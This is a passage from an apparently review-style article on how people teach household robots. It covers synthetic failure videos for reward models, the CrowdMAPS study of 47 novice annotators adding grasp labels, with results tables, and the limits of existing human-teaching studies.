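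Artificial failures are safer than real ones. *RoboReward* (2026) creates them from successful recordings, by pairing a video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil or cutting the video off before the robot finishes. When the researchers left out the shortened videos, the model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.075. But the shortened videos only show unfinished tasks, not collisions. Simulators can produce collisions, though *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that the data share the simulator's limits, including its physics and the kinds of failure its designers thought of.

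Tian and colleagues also consider whether a model could do without examples of failure by estimating its own uncertainty. They reply that a model trained only on good behaviour cannot learn how often it wrongly approves bad behaviour. Another alternative is to write exact rules for success. This could work for known hazards, for example by setting a minimum distance between a knife and a person, but it is hard to write rules for everything that can go wrong in a home.

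### What 47 annotators added

The best recent evidence that inexperienced people can improve a real robot comes from *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026). Of its 47 annotators, 78.7% had never used a robot arm, and none operated one during the study. An expert first recorded demonstrations on a real arm. For each important point in these demonstrations, the annotators saw a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene in a web browser and dragged a virtual gripper to another suitable pose for the robot's next move. Each submission typically took 7 to 12 seconds on the four tasks with timing records.

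An ordinary demonstration labels each state with one action, the one the expert took. Song and colleagues trained policies with one, two, five or ten labels at each important point. The average success rate rose from 38.7% with one label to 51% with two, 58% with five and 74.2% with ten. The table gives the results by task, averaged over different numbers of demonstrations, with 25 trials of each policy. The last column shows how many of the annotators' submissions the researchers accepted.

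| Task | One label | Ten labels | Expert's label plus nine random variations | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cube in a drawer | 12% | 76% | 4% | 51% |
| Inserting a pole into a hole | 52% | 74% | 58% | 98% |
| Pouring | 52% | 84% | 45% | 66% |
| Sorting cubes | 23% | 62% | 23% | 83% |
| Pressing a light switch | 31% | 77% | 54% | 94% |

The random variations test whether a robot benefits simply from having more labels. They were about as spread out as people's labels for the same kind of move, but average success with them was only 43.3%. The annotators' labels therefore contained useful information that the random variations lacked.

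One reason that extra labels help is that they average out random differences between people. Song and colleagues show that the random variation in each training update is:

variation with K labels = (variation between actions) / K + variation between states

Ten independent labels reduce the first term by 90%. The second term stays the same because the annotators don't add new states. Extra labels also show the robot more than one good option, such as picking up either of two cubes first. The improvement was larger on sorting and light switches, which had clearly different options, than on inserting the pole.

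But the formula assumes that every label is valid, and a researcher checked each one to make sure. A label had to follow the expert's strategy, match the written instruction and be physically safe and sensible. The acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the check could also reject a good move that didn't fit the strategy. But the check did remove the kind of shared mistake that averaging cannot fix. Song and colleagues report no policy trained on unchecked labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain without the check, especially on the drawer task, where almost half of the submissions failed it.

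The annotators also helped policies that predict dense movements. Song and colleagues compared two additions to a set of expert demonstrations, each taking about the same robot time: more expert demonstrations, or demonstrations with ten labels at each important point. Average success rose from 26% to 53% with the extra expert demonstrations and to 73% with the ten labels. Without the annotators' contributions, the second addition reached only 40%. However, reaching the same performance took about 1.5 times as much human time with the annotators as with experts alone.

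This approach makes sense for a company with few robots and many willing helpers. It is less suitable for someone teaching a robot at home, who would need an expert to record the demonstrations, a digital model of each object and someone to check the labels. The annotators were also mostly students (64% graduate and 28% undergraduate).

### Who took part, and what the studies did not measure

The table lists some of the main studies in which people taught robots.

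| Study | Who took part | Whose preference or goal | What counted as success | Did a real robot act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, easy questions | 15 people in simulation and 12 with a robot | Their own | Ease of answering; in simulation, also preferring the final motion | Yes, for the 12 |
| Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, mini-golf | Ten people | Their own scores for the targets | Predicting new answers; ratings of the final shot | Yes |
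| Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, batches | Ten people new to the simulations | Their own | Sensible final behaviour | No |
| Palan and colleagues | 15 people, six with robotics experience | Assigned | Ratings of the final behaviour | Yes |
| Bobu and colleagues, corrections | 12 people, ten with technical backgrounds | Assigned | Closeness to the assigned motion; survey answers | Yes |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 16, 4 and 4 people on three tasks | Assigned style | Completing the task | On one task |
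| Vanc and colleagues | Eight people | Assigned | Successful replays | Yes |
| Merker and colleagues, comparisons | 12 people, average age 24 | Assigned | Reward under the assigned preference | No |
| Song and colleagues | 47 people, mostly students | Assigned strategy | Completing the task | Yes, but the annotators did not operate it |

Assigning participants a preference lets researchers measure how often people answer wrongly, but it also makes teaching easier, because participants don't have to work out what they want and have no reason to change their minds. When people use their own preferences, researchers can ask them whether they like the result or test whether the robot predicts their answers. Neither measure reliably detects a systematic mistake. If a person always overlooks the laptop, a robot that also ignores it will predict their answers well.

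People's impressions of a robot's progress can also be wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot could not learn, but its scripted movements and gaze made it seem to respond. Participants changed their timing and exaggerated their demonstrations to help it. The review covers only a small selection of the research, but it is a good reason to test a robot's behaviour as well as asking the teacher about it.

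Few studies include the older or less technical people who might use a household robot, and none of those in the table put the robot in a participant's home or followed the same teacher over several weeks of teaching. The studies in the table therefore do not show whether people would keep answering questions once the novelty wore off, how a robot should respond when members of a household disagree, or how much harm a wrong answer would do in daily use. They also do not show how much of a beginner's error is random. Researchers could start by asking people the same questions a week later, when changed answers would indicate either random error or a change of mind. To find systematic errors, they would also need to let people live with the resulting behaviour and see which of their unchanged answers they later regret.
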